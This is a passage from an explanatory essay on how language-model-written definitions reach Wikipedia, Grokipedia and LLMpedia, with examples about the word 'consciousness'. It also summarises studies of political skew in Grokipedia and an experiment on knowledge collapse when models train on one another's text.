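The experienced editors used models to find sources, improve wording, translate and format text. Sometimes this added information that an article lacked. One editor learned from ChatGPT about a hybrid missing from a vegetable's article, and he checked the fact before adding it. Editors also complained of invented references, unreliable commercial websites, and praise such as "it's one of the best". To deal with these problems, they judged whether a suggestion improved the article, checked it against sources, and rewrote it in Wikipedia's style, and one said he checked every word.

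Newcomers found this much harder, because they were still learning what Wikipedia allows. One said that even after several readings he couldn't tell which parts of a model's text to keep. An editor with 20 years' experience said that a new user would "just accept, accept, accept". Other editors often noticed the newcomers' model-written text quickly and objected to it, but they usually accepted the experienced editors' work. One editor received warm praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done.

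The model-written definitions most likely to survive on Wikipedia are therefore probably those that an experienced editor has checked. Checking should remove many errors, but it is less likely to reveal an omission. A neutral, well-sourced sentence can define consciousness as awareness, without mentioning its other senses, and pass every check these editors described, because those checks cover only what the sentence says. One editor compares several chatbots' answers for consistency, which could expose an invented fact. But if all the chatbots leave out the same sense of a word, their agreement will falsely reassure him.

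A model can also influence an article without supplying any of its text. One editor had models simplify medical and legal material so he could understand it before editing. If the simplified version used "conscious" only to mean "awake", he might define it that way in his own words, and no later reader could trace the definition to a model.

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 people who chose to use models, but did not examine what happened to definitions in the Wikipedia articles. The interviews show how a model's definition could enter an article, but not how often this happens.

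### Encyclopedias that models write

A model writes the articles on Grokipedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025). About 56% of the articles collected for that study were adapted from Wikipedia under its licence, and these were on average 90% similar to the originals. Grokipedia therefore probably began with many of Wikipedia's definitions. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that later versions appear to depend less on Wikipedia's text.

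In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) examined which articles xAI's model had rewritten and which it had copied. Other things being equal, the model was more likely to rewrite articles with many references or many recent reverts, and more likely to copy the most popular ones. Some reverts come from disputes over wording, so the model may have rewritten disputed articles especially often.

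When Grokipedia rewrites a Wikipedia article about a disputed definition, readers lose Wikipedia's record of the argument. Hadad and colleagues point out that Grokipedia's readers get a single synthesized text, and that the model chooses between sources and competing accounts as it generates that text. Users can propose changes, but a language model accepts or rejects them.

Hadad and colleagues also compared the leads of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The leads were broadly similar in tone, although Grokipedia used more language of praise or conflict on some topics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier work in which both encyclopedias leaned left overall, but Grokipedia was modestly and consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

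*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares biographies of 1,614 politicians as they stood in November 2026. On average, Grokipedia's versions moved Republicans to the right and did not move Democrats. In one example, Wikipedia reports that a politician signed a bill restricting abortion, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate" who signed it. The comparison shows a model's choice of words shifting in a consistent direction across many articles, although calling someone "pro-life" doesn't define anything.

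None of these comparisons looks at how the encyclopedias define disputed words. LLMpedia allows a small comparison because its models write articles entirely from what they learned in training. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports on about 1.3 million articles from three families of models and finds that the models failed more often through omission than through error. *LLMpedia* (2026) adds that 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia article.

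LLMpedia's article on consciousness, written by DeepSeek V3.2, opens by defining the word as awareness of one's own existence, mental life and surroundings, combined with the ability to think about them. The lead calls consciousness mysterious but, unlike the lead of Wikipedia's article, doesn't mention any dispute about the word. The article doesn't discuss the difficulty of defining it until the next section, which also mentions wakefulness, self-awareness and subjective experience.

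The opening definition also fits badly with the rest of the article. Taken literally, it means that a creature is conscious only if it can think about its own existence, which would exclude newborn babies and probably most animals. Yet a later section cites a declaration that many animals probably have the brain structures needed for consciousness. The article switches between senses of "consciousness" without marking the change.

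Llama 3.3-70B wrote another version, LLMpedia's *Consciousness*. Its opening sentence is about Descartes, Locke and Chalmers and doesn't define the word. Two articles are far too few to show how models usually write about disputed words, but they show that a model can cover all four common senses in an article and still give only one definition in the lead, the part other websites are most likely to copy.

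### Training models on one another's text

If later models learn from pages like these, some definitions could disappear. Researchers call the general danger knowledge collapse, in which what people know and models produce narrows to a small and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether having several different models helps. "Epistemic diversity" in their title means differences between models, not the range of answers one model offers.

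They used very small models, OPT-125M and GPT-2, and a collection of text from Wikipedia. The main experiment had these steps:

1. They divided about 800,000 tokens equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model, and trained each copy on its own share.
2. Each copy read passages from its share and wrote a continuation of each one.
3. They pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the copies, and trained the copies again. They did this for ten rounds.

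After each round they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to real text it hasn't seen. The total amount of text stayed the same regardless of the number of copies, so each of the 16 copies had only a sixteenth of it.

A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text to learn from, but it improved over time. With larger models of 350 million parameters, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, the most that Hodel and West tried. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped, especially with a single model, but hardly changed the best number of models.

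The experiment supports the idea that variety among models slows the damage, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge than the title suggests. Perplexity measures how well models predict Wikipedia's text, not how many ideas or definitions they can give. A model could get better at predicting typical sentences about consciousness while losing a rare sense of the word. The models were also thousands of times smaller than current chatbots, and in the main experiment they learned only from generated text after the first round. Developers keep adding human-written text, which protected the rarer definition in the table above.

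Dividing the text meant that each model received different text and also less of it. Hodel and West ran further tests and concluded that the amount of text could not fully explain the results. In one test, they paired an OPT model with a GPT-2 model and gave both the same text at the start. The mixed pair did better than two copies of either model. Adding more similar models did not prevent the decline.

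This suggests that the number of chatbots matters less than whether they define terms differently. If ten companies' models all defined consciousness as awareness, they would offer little more variety than one model. A model trained on medical text and another trained on philosophy might keep more senses of the word in circulation, but nobody has yet tested that with definitions.
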